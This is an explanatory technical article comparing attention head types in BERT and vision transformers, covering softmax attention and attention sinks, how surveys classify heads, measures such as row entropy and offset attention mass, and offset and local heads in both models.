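# Attention head types in bidirectional encoders: BERT and vision transformers compared

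## What BERT and vision transformers have in common

BERT and the vision transformer (ViT) are neural networks that turn an input into a set of vectors, one for each piece of it. The pieces are words and word fragments for BERT, and small squares of an image for a ViT. Software built on these networks uses the vectors for tasks such as finding an answer in a passage or naming what a photograph shows. Google researchers built BERT in 2018 and the ViT in 2020. Both are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation, and the networks differ far less than their inputs do.

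BERT and the ViT both process their input as pieces called tokens, and an image token is called a patch. Within each layer, tokens exchange information through attention heads, which are parallel units that determine how much each token takes from each other token, and what it takes. In both models, every token can attend to every other token, before and after it, which makes them bidirectional encoders. GPT and its descendants are causal decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

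Researchers who examined individual heads found recognizable patterns. Some heads attend to the next word or to the patch below, some spread their attention over the whole input, and some put nearly all of it on a token that seems to carry no information. Several of these patterns appear in both BERT and ViTs. Bidirectional attention may explain the overlap, but judging that requires knowing how a head works and what else the two models share.

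### Inside one attention head

A token enters a layer as a vector, which in the standard BERT and ViT has 768 numbers. The head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head compares its query with the key of every token *j* by taking their dot product, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides that number by the square root of the key's length, d. The result is a score, or logit, for each pair of tokens:

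$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns the logits of token *i* into weights, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})} \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the query and key vectors. If the entries of two vectors of length d were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so with 64 entries a typical undivided score would be about 8 or -8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would make the softmax's gradients very small, leaving training with little effect on it.

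The weights α for all pairs of tokens make up the head's attention map, a table with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token. Most of the evidence about head types comes from these maps. They show the weights, which are computed from queries and keys, but not the value vectors that the weights multiply. A token with a weight of 0.9 therefore contributes very little if its value vector is tiny.

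One more matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers, and the layer adds these to token *i*'s existing vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the sum of the token's original vector and everything that layers have added to it so far the residual stream. Textbooks describe joining the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own matrix and adding up the outputs. They were writing about causal decoders, but the algebra also holds for encoders.

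So each head adds one term to a sum, and a head that adds a zero vector leaves the token unchanged. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and adds its own output to the stream, so only the heads move information between tokens.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

Take an input of three tokens, and suppose that one of them has logits of 2, 1 and 0 towards the three. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the value vectors, cut down to two numbers for the example, are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), the head's result is

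$$0.665\,(3,0) + 0.245\,(0,2) + 0.090\,(-1,1) \approx (1.91,\ 0.58)$$

The weights always sum to 1 because the softmax divides by the total. If every logit drops by 10, to −8, −9 and −10, as if none of the three keys matched the query, the weights don't change, since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all three logits are −10, each token gets a third of the attention, and the head adds the plain average of the values, (0.67, 1.00), to the residual stream. The head's update is therefore about as large when every key matches poorly as when one matches well.

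The blog post *Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023) treats this as a design error. Softmax suits a choice among alternatives, where one must be selected. A head's output is an optional addition, but softmax provides no way to omit it.

A head can come close to doing nothing, even though its attention weights must sum to 1, if nearly all the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the third token's value vector shrinks to (0.1, 0) and the logits are 0, 0 and 5. The third token then takes 98.7% of the attention, and the result is about (0.12, 0.01), much smaller than in the other cases.

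An attention head can't give a token a weight of exactly zero, because softmax would need an infinite gap between logits. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argue that training therefore keeps pushing the gap wider, and that this produces the extreme activations seen in trained transformers. They tested this by pre-training BERT with a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly below zero and then sets negative ones to zero. In their best setting, any weight under about 0.03 becomes zero, so a row spread evenly over 128 tokens, at 0.008 each, becomes all zeros. The largest activation fell from around 735 to around 20, and the model predicted hidden words slightly better than with the ordinary softmax. Because the experiment changed the softmax but not the text, it is good evidence that the extreme activations come from the softmax formula.

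*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) supports this intuition with a proof in a restricted setting. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. A one-layer softmax model can make its worst error arbitrarily small only by putting nearly all its attention on the contentless first token at every position without a trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees this for at least one layer at some position. If the softmax is replaced with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the rest to sum to 1, a single layer can solve the task with no attention on the first token. The theorems concern causal attention on an artificial task, so they don't directly cover BERT or ViTs, but these models use the same softmax normalisation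 that the proofs depend on.

Some recent decoders allow a head's attention weights to sum to less than 1. Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator; with three logits of −10, the weights then total about 0.0001. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes open models in which every head has a learned term in the denominator, so that it can "pay no attention to any tokens". The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with the same mechanism. The original BERT and ViT lack such a term, so the weights in every row of every attention map must sum to 1, whether or not any token is useful to the head.

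### Two models of the same size

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) released two sizes of its model, and most studies of the model's heads use the smaller, BERT-base. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a transformer to images with as few changes as possible and copied the dimensions of its Base model directly from BERT. Attention studies usually use ViT-B/16, where 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

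| | BERT-base | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and heads | 12 layers of 12 heads | 12 layers of 12 heads |
| Numbers per token vector | 768 | 768 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 86 million |
| Input in the main attention studies | text of up to 128 tokens | 196 patches (14 by 14), plus [CLS] |
| Special tokens | [CLS] and [SEP] | [CLS] |
| Position | a learned vector for each place in the text | a learned vector for each place in the patch sequence |
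| Layer normalisation | after each addition to the stream | before each block |

The text length in the BERT column comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which extracted attention maps for 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia. Each consisted of [CLS], a paragraph, [SEP], the next paragraph and a second [SEP]. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, but the study used 128, the length at which Devlin and colleagues ran 90% of BERT's training steps. The nearest equivalent for ViTs is *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022), which used 5,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

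In both models, [CLS] represents the whole input, and its final vector is passed to the classifier. The ViT has this token largely because text models do. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch vectors worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate. A ViT has no equivalent of [SEP], which marks the end of a text segment, because an image is a single segment. Each BERT input in Clark and colleagues' study therefore contains three tokens that hold no text, [CLS] and two [SEP]s, while [CLS] is the only token in a ViT input that holds no part of the image.

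Reordering the tokens only reorders the attention weights, unless the token vectors include position information. BERT therefore adds to each token's vector a learned vector for its position and another for whether it belongs to the first or second segment. The ViT numbers its patches in reading order and learns one vector per number. This scheme does not specify that, in a grid 14 patches wide, patch 15 is directly below patch 1.

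The trained ViT still learns the grid. Patches that lie close together end up with similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried two-dimensional and relative position schemes. In a test with five labelled images per class, plain numbering reached 64.2% accuracy and both alternatives reached 64.0%, compared with 61.4% without position information. A ViT head that attends to the patch below has therefore learned a two-dimensional relation that was not built in, and a BERT head that attends to the next word has learned its one-dimensional relation in a similar way.

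The placement of layer normalisation, shown in the last row of the table, determines whether the residual stream stays the same when heads add nothing to it. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. A ViT normalises the copy of the stream that enters each block, so a head output of zero leaves the stream itself unchanged. BERT, like the original transformer, normalises the stream after adding the heads' output, so the stream is rescaled at every step even if the heads add nothing.

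### What the models learn to predict

BERT has two training tasks, neither of which needs human labels. In masked language modelling, the model predicts the original identity of 15% of the tokens, most of which have been replaced with [MASK]. In next-sentence prediction, it uses the final [CLS] vector to predict whether the second segment followed the first in the source text.

The masking is a consequence of two-way attention. A causal decoder can train by predicting each next word, but in a bidirectional model other positions could attend to that word, and within a few layers the model could copy it. This complicates any comparison of BERT with GPT. Devlin and colleagues describe BERT-base and the first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from the direction of attention, but that difference also required a different training objective.

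ViTs have no single standard objective. The original learned from labels, predicting the category of each image. Walmer and colleagues compare six ViTs that cover the main alternatives:

- Label training uses human-assigned categories, as in the original.
- Image-text matching, the method of CLIP, pairs images with their captions.
- Contrastive learning, which they represent with DINO and MoCo-v3, trains the model to recognise altered views of the same picture.
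- Masked reconstruction, the method of MAE and BEiT, trains the model to fill in missing parts of the image and is the closest relative of BERT's word-guessing.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already tried a version of masked reconstruction, in which the model predicted the average colour of corrupted patches. The model reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image classification test, which was 2 percentage points better than training from scratch and 4 points worse than pre-training on labelled images.

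The training objective also determines which output vectors are trained directly. BERT receives a training signal at every masked position, while a ViT trained on labels receives one only through [CLS]. The classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, so the patch vectors from the last layer are unused. The patch rows in that layer's attention maps come from parameters trained only for their effect on [CLS], so they are weak evidence of a head's purpose.

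The training objective affects which types of attention heads a model has. Walmer and colleagues compare ViTs with the same architecture and find that those trained with labels, CLIP, DINO or MoCo have only long-range heads in their last layers, while those trained with MAE or BEiT have both short-range and long-range heads there.

### What a comparison can settle

BERT and a label-trained ViT differ in data, objective, special tokens, where normalisation happens and how many tokens receive a training signal. If a head type appears in both despite these differences, that suggests a common cause. Two-way attention is one candidate, but the models also share the softmax, the residual stream, learned position vectors and even their dimensions. Causal decoders also have the softmax and the residual stream.

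Differences between BERT and ViTs are harder to interpret. If BERT has a kind of head that ViTs lack, the reason could be that language has syntax, that BERT was trained to predict masked words, or just that its input contained a [SEP] token. Comparing BERT with MAE or BEiT removes most of the difference in training objective but not the difference in data, so it is also useful to study encoders for other kinds of input.

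Both models are also old designs. ModernBERT, which *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) presents as a successor to BERT, takes up to 8,192 tokens, encodes position by rotating vectors, and alternates layers of global attention with layers in which each token can attend only to nearby tokens. Some findings about BERT-base's heads may not apply to an encoder like this, whose architecture builds in the local attention that BERT had to learn.

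With those limits in mind, we can consider each head type in turn and ask whether it comes from two-way attention, text, images, a particular training objective or the softmax.

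## How heads are sorted into types, and how to compare text with images

Most of the evidence about head types comes from four surveys, two of BERT and two of ViTs. They use different measures and labels, and none was designed to compare text with images. A "diagonal" head in a BERT survey may be the same type as a "relative position" head in a ViT survey, but this needs checking.

### What the four surveys did

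Clark and colleagues ran the pre-trained BERT-base model on 1,000 Wikipedia segments without masking any words. For each of its 144 heads, they averaged the share of attention on the previous, current and next tokens, the share on special tokens and punctuation, and a measure of how widely the attention spreads.

They also tested whether heads follow grammar. For each word, they treated the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, and checked it against the grammatical relations marked in a collection of newspaper sentences. Many grammatically related words are close together, so they also compared each head with the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left". BERT splits about 8% of words into several tokens, so they first converted attention between tokens into attention between words. They summed the attention to a split word's tokens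 and averaged the attention from them, which keeps the total attention from each word at 1.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked at attention maps as pictures. After inspecting many of them by eye, they settled on five shapes:

- Vertical maps have bright columns, mainly at [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal maps have a line formed by attention to the previous or next token.
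- Vertical-and-diagonal maps combine the two.
- Block maps have bright squares, because each token attends within its own sentence.
- Heterogeneous maps change with the input and have no distinct structure.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand, and 30% were vertical. They then trained a small image classifier on the labelled maps and applied it to up to 1,000 examples from each of several language tasks. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 on the labelled maps. Depending on the task, the classifier put between 32% and 61% of maps in the heterogeneous class. They treat these figures as upper limits on the share of heads that could capture linguistic structure, because the class includes every map that doesn't fit the other four.

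The two ends of that range come from similar tasks, judging whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing. The maps came from copies of BERT fine-tuned on each task, whereas Clark and colleagues used BERT as released. The proportions therefore depend on the task and dataset as well as on BERT, and are a poor guide to how many heads of each kind BERT has in general.

For images, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Self-Attention in Vision Transformers*, studied DeiT-Base, a ViT with the same 12 layers of 12 heads. They averaged each head's map over all 1,281,168 training images in ImageNet. Each average map has 196 rows, one for each patch, and 197 columns, one for each patch and one for [CLS]. They sorted the heads into three types: relative-position heads, which attend to places at a certain offset from the attending patch; absolute-position heads, which attend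 to the same place whichever patch is attending; and content-based heads, whose average maps are dense with no sharp peak. They wanted to find parts of the map that the model could skip to save computation, so they cared more about where attention usually falls than about why. They also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it, so brightness shows where a head attends most but not how much attention that place gets.

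Walmer and colleagues used far fewer images, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet categories, but they compared six training methods, so theirs is the only one of the four surveys that can show whether a pattern in ViTs persists when the training objective changes. Before averaging, they shifted each patch's attention map so that the attending patch sat at the centre. A head that attends to the patch below appears as a stripe across a 196-row table in an ordinary average map, but as a single bright spot just below the centre after this shift.

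The re-centred maps showed several kinds of local head. In strict local heads, each patch attends almost only to itself. In soft local heads, it attends to a wider neighbourhood around itself, and in axial heads that neighbourhood is stretched along a row or column. In offset local heads, the patch attends to a position to one side of it. Re-centring works only for patches, since [CLS] has no position in the image.

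### Measuring a map

Three measures cover most of what these surveys counted. Attention mass at an offset is the average weight that tokens give to the token at a fixed displacement, such as one place to the right. Row entropy measures how widely one token spreads its attention. For token *i* in an input of *N* tokens, it is

$$H(\alpha_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and ln *N* if each of the *N* tokens gets an equal share. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Average attention distance weights the distance from token *i* to each token *j* by the attention from *i* to *j*, then averages over the attending tokens.

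Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, wrote three related scores for speech models. For one recording they are globalness (G), verticality (V) and diagonality (D):

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(\alpha_i) \qquad V = -H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \alpha_i\right) \qquad D = -\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j |i-j|\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Each score is an average over all the recordings. Globalness is the mean entropy of the rows. Verticality is the negative entropy of the mean row, which gives the share of attention that each token receives. Diagonality is the negative average distance between a token and its targets, divided by the length of the input, so heads with nearby targets score highest.

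The first two scores are enough to distinguish three basic shapes of attention map. In a four-token example, the first map is uniform, in the second every token attends to the first token, and in the third each token attends to the next, with the last attending to the first.

$$\begin{pmatrix} \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 \\ \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 \\ \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 \\ \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 & \frac14 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

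| Map | Mean row entropy | Entropy of the mean row |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| One column | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclic next token | 0 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |

In both the one-column map and the next-token map, every token puts all its attention on a single token, so row entropy alone cannot separate them. The mean row can, because the first token receives all the attention in the one-column map, while each token receives a quarter of it in the next-token map. No map can have a row entropy of ln 4 and a mean-row entropy of 0, because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies.

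These two numbers still can't identify an offset head. Suppose tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 attend to tokens 3, 1, 4 and 2. The scores are again 0 and ln 4, although the displacement varies from token to token. A head that linked each word to its grammatical partner could produce such a map. Attention mass at an offset distinguishes the two cases. The mass one place to the right, counting the wrap-around, is 1 for the cyclic map and 1/4 for the scrambled one. Diagonality is less useful here because it measures how near the targets are, not whether the displacement is constant.

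Researchers still use measures of this kind. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), for example, compares ViT heads by mean distance in patches, entropy in nats, and attention to the extra tokens placed before the patches.

### Putting text and images on one scale

The same number can mean different things in the two models, because a ViT input has more tokens and its tokens form a grid. In the table, the chance level is uniform attention over 128 tokens for BERT and 197 for ViT-B/16.

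| | BERT-base | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance attention to one token | 1/128, or 0.8% | 1/197, or 0.5% |
| Chance attention to the separators | 1/64, or 1.6%, for two [SEP]s | none in the input |
| Maximum row entropy | ln 128 = 4.85 nats | ln 197 = 5.28 nats |
| Adjacent tokens | 2 | up to 8 |
| Places from a token to its neighbour in the sequence | 1 | 1 for the patch beside it, 14 for the patch below |
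| Average distance if patches or words get equal attention | a third of the text's length | just over half the image's width |

If a BERT head puts 5% of its attention on the two [SEP] tokens and a ViT head puts 5% on [CLS], the BERT head is at about 3 times chance and the ViT head at about 10 times. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this in BERT. It chooses a set of target tokens, such as the separators or all tokens within two places of the attending token, and divides the average attention per target token by the average per token in the whole input, so chance is always 1. The drawback is that the ratio's maximum depends on the input. A head that put all its attention on the two [SEP]s would score 64, while a ViT head that put all its attention on [CLS] would score 197. It's safer to look at both the raw share and the ratio.

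Entropy has a similar problem. A row with an entropy of 4 nats is as spread out as one that divides its attention equally among about 55 tokens, since e⁴ ≈ 55. But 4 nats is 82% of the maximum entropy in BERT and 76% in the ViT. Either the equivalent number of tokens or the percentage of the maximum can be used for a comparison. The first measures how many tokens the attention is spread over, and the second measures how close it is to uniform. A raw threshold in nats is easier to exceed in the model with more tokens.

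Distance needs the most care, because the patch directly below another comes 14 places later in the ViT's sequence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, show a head that attends to the patch 14 places ahead. Yang and colleagues' diagonality score would count the patch below as 14 times as far away as the patch to the right, though each is one step away on the grid. It would also count the last patch of one row and the first patch of the next as neighbours, though they are on opposite sides of the image. Applying the score to a ViT therefore requires replacing the difference between sequence numbers with distance on the grid.

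Walmer and colleagues measure distance on a square with sides of length 1, so they can also compare models with different patch sizes. Li and colleagues object that a single average discards too much. A head that attends to a ring of patches at medium range can have the same average distance as one that divides its attention between near and far patches. To distinguish the two cases, Li and colleagues report the attention per patch at each number of steps from the attending patch, counting diagonal steps.

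Edges also affect the comparison. In a text of 128 tokens, 127 have a next token, but only 182 of an image's 196 patches have a patch below them. A perfect patch-below head therefore scores only 93% when the average includes every patch, while a perfect next-token head scores 99%.

### Which labels match

Two more sets of labels help with the comparison. Li and colleagues sorted ViT attention maps into 13 patterns made from four basic shapes: diagonal, horizontal, vertical and block. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) grouped the 384 heads of BERT-large by clustering, without hand-labelled examples. They described each head by how much its tokens attend to themselves, to special tokens and punctuation, and to tokens in 16 distance ranges. They named the four resulting groups dense, diagonal, vertical, and dense and vertical.

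| Type | Labels for BERT | Labels for ViTs | Basis of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset head | next-token or previous-token (Clark and colleagues); diagonal (Kovaleva and colleagues) | offset local (Walmer and colleagues); some relative-position heads (Kim and colleagues) | The same measure, attention mass at a fixed displacement |
| Neighbourhood head | local (Pande and colleagues) | soft local and axial local (Walmer and colleagues) | Nearness, on a line for text and on a grid for images |
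| Broad head | high-entropy (Clark and colleagues); dense (Guan and colleagues) | global (Walmer and colleagues) | **Shape only**: a global head has distant targets, which may be few |
| Head that uses a sink | vertical (Kovaleva and colleagues; Guan and colleagues) | absolute-position (Kim and colleagues); some vertical patterns (Li and colleagues) | **Shape only**: a column shows that a token draws attention, but not why |
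| Content-driven head | heads that match a grammatical relation (Clark and colleagues); some heterogeneous maps (Kovaleva and colleagues) | content-based (Kim and colleagues); block and some vertical patterns (Li and colleagues) | Dependence on the input; the maps share no shape |
| Block pattern | block (Kovaleva and colleagues) | block (Li and colleagues) | **Shape only**: a sentence in BERT, a region of an object in a ViT |

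Vertical maps are the easiest to misread. In BERT, the bright columns are usually at [CLS] or [SEP], which hold no text. In ViTs, Li and colleagues found columns over meaningful parts of the picture, such as a cat's face. Two heads can therefore have maps of the same shape even though one collects information about the main object and the other adds almost nothing to its tokens. Telling them apart requires examining the value vectors or running an experiment that removes the head.

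### What averaging over inputs hides

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that heads with dense average attention maps are "content-based". A dense average is weak evidence for this, because averaging can make a content-driven head look exactly like one that attends broadly.

Suppose a head puts all its attention on whichever of four tokens shows an animal, and the animal is in a different place in each of four images. Each image's attention map has all its weight in one column, so the average entropy of its rows and the entropy of its average row are both 0. Averaging the four maps puts 1/4 in every cell, which raises both scores to ln 4, the same as for a head that attends equally to all four tokens.

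The solution is to compute the score for each input and then average the scores. Clark and colleagues did this for row entropy, and Yang and colleagues did it for all three of their scores. Kim and colleagues averaged the maps first, although they also examined one such head on a single photograph and saw it follow the main object. Re-centring the maps doesn't solve the problem, because the animal lies in a different direction from each attending patch, so averaging still blurs its position.

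Averaging can also make a content-driven head look positional. Photographers tend to place their subject in the middle, so a head that attends to the subject will have a bright centre in its average map. Walmer and colleagues give this explanation for the round central blobs in the average [CLS] maps of DINO and MoCo.

Comparing a head's attention maps across images directly tests whether its attention depends on image content. Li and colleagues did this with 1,000 photographs. They compressed each map with a neural network, then plotted the maps in two dimensions so that similar ones were close together. For some heads, which they call content-agnostic, the maps from all the photographs formed a tight group of their own. The maps of content-relevant heads were scattered over a large mixed region.

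Averaging scores is safer than averaging attention maps, but a few unusual inputs can still dominate the average. Pande and colleagues found that scores were skewed across sentences. In one example, a head's average score would be high enough to assign it a role, but a statistical test did not support that role.

### Sharp labels for gradual differences

Most of these measures vary continuously, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for each type. Clark and colleagues single out heads that put more than 50% of their attention on the next or previous token. Pande and colleagues assign a role when a head's mean score is significantly above 3 times chance, so the cutoff depends on the share of tokens that count toward the role. It is just under 5% of the attention for the two [SEP]s in a 128-token text, but 30% for two special tokens in a 20-token sentence.

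Pande and colleagues defend their threshold by noting that the test is rarely unclear, since only 1.8% of the p-values lie between 0.05 and 0.95. But they used 1,000 inputs for each test, so even a mean slightly above or below the threshold can give a clear result. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, a head with a mean of 3.1 would pass with a p-value of about 0.02, and a head with a mean of 2.9 would fail with a p-value of about 0.98. The clear results show that they estimated the means precisely, but are little evidence that heads fall into separate groups. Their method does let a head have several roles, and one head qualified for eight of the nine they tested.

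Methods without a threshold have a similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues rank all the heads on each of three scores and give each head the label for which it ranks highest, so even a head with middling scores on all three gets a type. Guan and colleagues chose four clusters after looking at a plot. Three or five clusters were also stable, but people couldn't interpret them. The largest of the four clusters, with about a third of the heads, mixed dense and vertical patterns.

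*Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a continuum. It describes a vision transformer whose attention weights split into a factor for position and a factor for content. Most heads balance the two fairly evenly, and the few that depend strongly on one or the other are concentrated in the early layers. The model encodes position differently from ViT-B/16, so the balance may differ there, but the result fits Li and colleagues' plots, in which some early heads are separate from the rest and later ones overlap. Offset heads may therefore be a distinct type even if broad and content-driven heads are not. For the other types, a proportion such as Kovaleva and colleagues' 30% depends heavily on the labelling rule, so comparing it with a proportion from a ViT survey would be of little use.

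An automatic classifier that worked on both BERT and ViTs would at least apply one rule to everything, but there appears to be none from 2025 or 2026. Recent methods stay with one kind of model:

- Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, cluster the heads of DINOv2, a self-supervised ViT, over 50,000 images. They find smooth transitions between many neighbouring layers.
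- *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) clusters maps from language models and concludes that the field needs a more detailed taxonomy.
- *DeAR* (2026) sorts the heads of a vision-language model by concepts such as colour and shape, with a "mixed" class for intermediate scores.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to offering a shared measure, applying one score to text, vision and audio models. The score measures how symmetric the combined query and key matrices are, or how little the match between two tokens changes when they swap roles. It uses the weights of a whole layer, so it doesn't require averaging over inputs, but it can't identify the type of any single head.

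## Heads that attend to a fixed neighbour

Offset heads are the easiest type to compare across text and images, but they are rare in BERT-base. Clark and colleagues found that nine of its 144 heads put, on average, more than half of their attention on the token directly before or after the current one.

### Next-token and previous-token heads in BERT

Four of the nine heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, attend to the previous token. The other five attend to the next token, with two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6. Each of these heads is at more than 60 times chance.

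In *ExBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) examined the output of one such head. They took its output for the word "of" in a sentence containing "the din of her city", then searched an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 words where the head's output was most similar. In all 50 cases the head attended most to the following word. The matches tended to be prepositions, like "of", and the words after them tended to be possessives, like "her". Hoover and colleagues conclude that the head has learned to look for possessives. But a head that always attends to the next word would give the same result, because its output is a transformed copy of that word's vector, and similar words have similar vectors. The head is in the third layer, and Clark and colleagues count one next-token head in that layer, so the two are probably the same.

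A purely positional head can still capture many grammatical relations. In Clark and colleagues' test sentences, always picking the next word correctly identifies the modified noun for 70.2% of nouns that modify another noun, and the main verb for 71.5% of auxiliary verbs. The best BERT head for noun modifiers reaches 70.4%, hardly better than this rule.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured the direction of attention across all heads, including those that don't focus on a single token. They ran BERT-base on 1,800 sentence pairs of at most 64 tokens, added up the attention at each relative position, and corrected for how often each position occurs. More of the attention goes to preceding tokens in the early layers and to following tokens in the later layers. German and Arabic versions of BERT show the same shift. Pascual and colleagues suggest that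 BERT, like a human reader, processes language from left to right.

That reading is doubtful. The offset heads show the opposite pattern, since four of the five next-token heads are in the first three layers, but only one of the four previous-token heads is. The special tokens could also produce the shift by themselves. [CLS] is the first token and the final [SEP] is the last, and Clark and colleagues found that early heads attend heavily to [CLS] and middle heads to [SEP]. Pascual and colleagues describe no step that removes these tokens from the totals. Their correction for rare displacements may amplify the effect, because the longest displacements in any text end at [CLS] or [SEP].

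Their second analysis also weakens the left-to-right account. They used gradients to trace each head's output to the input tokens, and the difference between past and future tokens became much smaller, especially after layer 4. By then, the vectors that a head attends to already contain context from elsewhere in the text. The same applies to offset heads. A next-token head in layer 1 collects information about the next word, while one in layer 6 collects from a vector at the next position that may by then include information from much of the sentence.

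### Local and offset heads in vision transformers

Walmer and colleagues found offset heads under all six of the training methods they compared, alongside strict, soft and axial local heads. The offsets were vertical or horizontal.

Li and colleagues found a particularly orderly set of these heads in a label-trained ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads. In the second layer, four heads attend to the neighbouring patches, one each to the right, below, to the left and above. Four heads in the third layer do the same. Two such heads in sequence can bring in information from a diagonal neighbour, one step across and then one step down. In the middle layers, some heads attend to several patches above or below at once.

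The first layer of this ViT also has a strict local head, one of the two most important heads in the model. When Li and colleagues removed it, the correct label for a photograph of a macaw dropped out of the model's top five guesses. They suggest that early layers need such a head to avoid overlooking details, though the residual stream already preserves each patch's own vector. The head adds a learned transformation of that vector. Such heads appear to be less useful in BERT, since Clark and colleagues found that most of its heads put little attention on the current token.

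The best-documented offset head in a ViT is head 4-2 of DeiT-Base (numbered from 0, so the third head of the fifth layer), which Kim and colleagues described in 2021. Its average map has a sharp line where each patch attends to the patch directly below. The 14 patches in the bottom row have no patch below them and attend to [CLS] instead. If the head followed this pattern perfectly, [CLS] would receive 14/196 of its attention, or about 7%. That is 14 times chance, even though all the other patches would give [CLS] no attention. In a survey that measured only average attention to [CLS], this edge effect could be mistaken for a general tendency to attend to [CLS].

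Li and colleagues saw the same fallback in the four offset heads of their model's third layer, in all four directions. One expert they consulted compared the patch-below head to a relay that carries information down the image row by row and passes the result to [CLS]. The comparison is loose, because a single head moves information by only one patch, and carrying it across all 14 rows would take more layers than the model has.

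Kim and colleagues also described a less exact head, 1-7, which attends to the horizontal and vertical neighbours of each patch. Its pattern resembles a convolution, the standard operation of older image networks, but the weights vary from patch to patch.

Walmer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had drawn attention to offset heads in ViTs, although head 4-2 had already appeared in Kim and colleagues' paper. Walmer and colleagues added evidence that such heads appear under very different training methods.

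### How a head finds the token next door

An offset head has to produce a high logit for one displacement, whatever the tokens contain. In a model that adds position vectors to its tokens, as BERT and the original ViT do, token *i* enters the first layer as $x_i + p_i$, its content plus its position. If *M* stands for the head's query and key matrices multiplied together, the logit before scaling splits into four parts:

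$$x_i M x_j^\top + x_i M p_j^\top + p_i M x_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

Only the position-with-position part of the attention score is independent of content, so in an offset head it has to outweigh the other parts. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates these parts in trained models such as DINOv2 and reports that some heads specialise in matching position with position, although content-with-content matching accounts for most of the attention energy overall.

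A small example shows how the last part can act as a shift. Suppose a text has eight tokens, and the position vector of token *i* is a point on a circle at an angle of 45*i* degrees. The key matrix leaves this vector alone. The query matrix turns it forward by 45 degrees, so the query of token 3 points at 180 degrees, exactly where the key of token 4 points. With ω for the angle per step, δ for the preferred displacement and *a* for the size of the logit at a perfect match, the logit is

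$$s_{ij} = a\cos\big(\omega\,(j - i - \delta)\big)$$

Here δ is 1. If *a* is 20, token 3 has a logit of 20 towards token 4, 14.1 towards tokens 3 and 5, and 0 or less towards the rest. The softmax gives token 4 a weight of 99.4%. If *a* is 2, token 4 gets 41% and tokens 3 and 5 get 23% each, so the same shift produces more diffuse attention.

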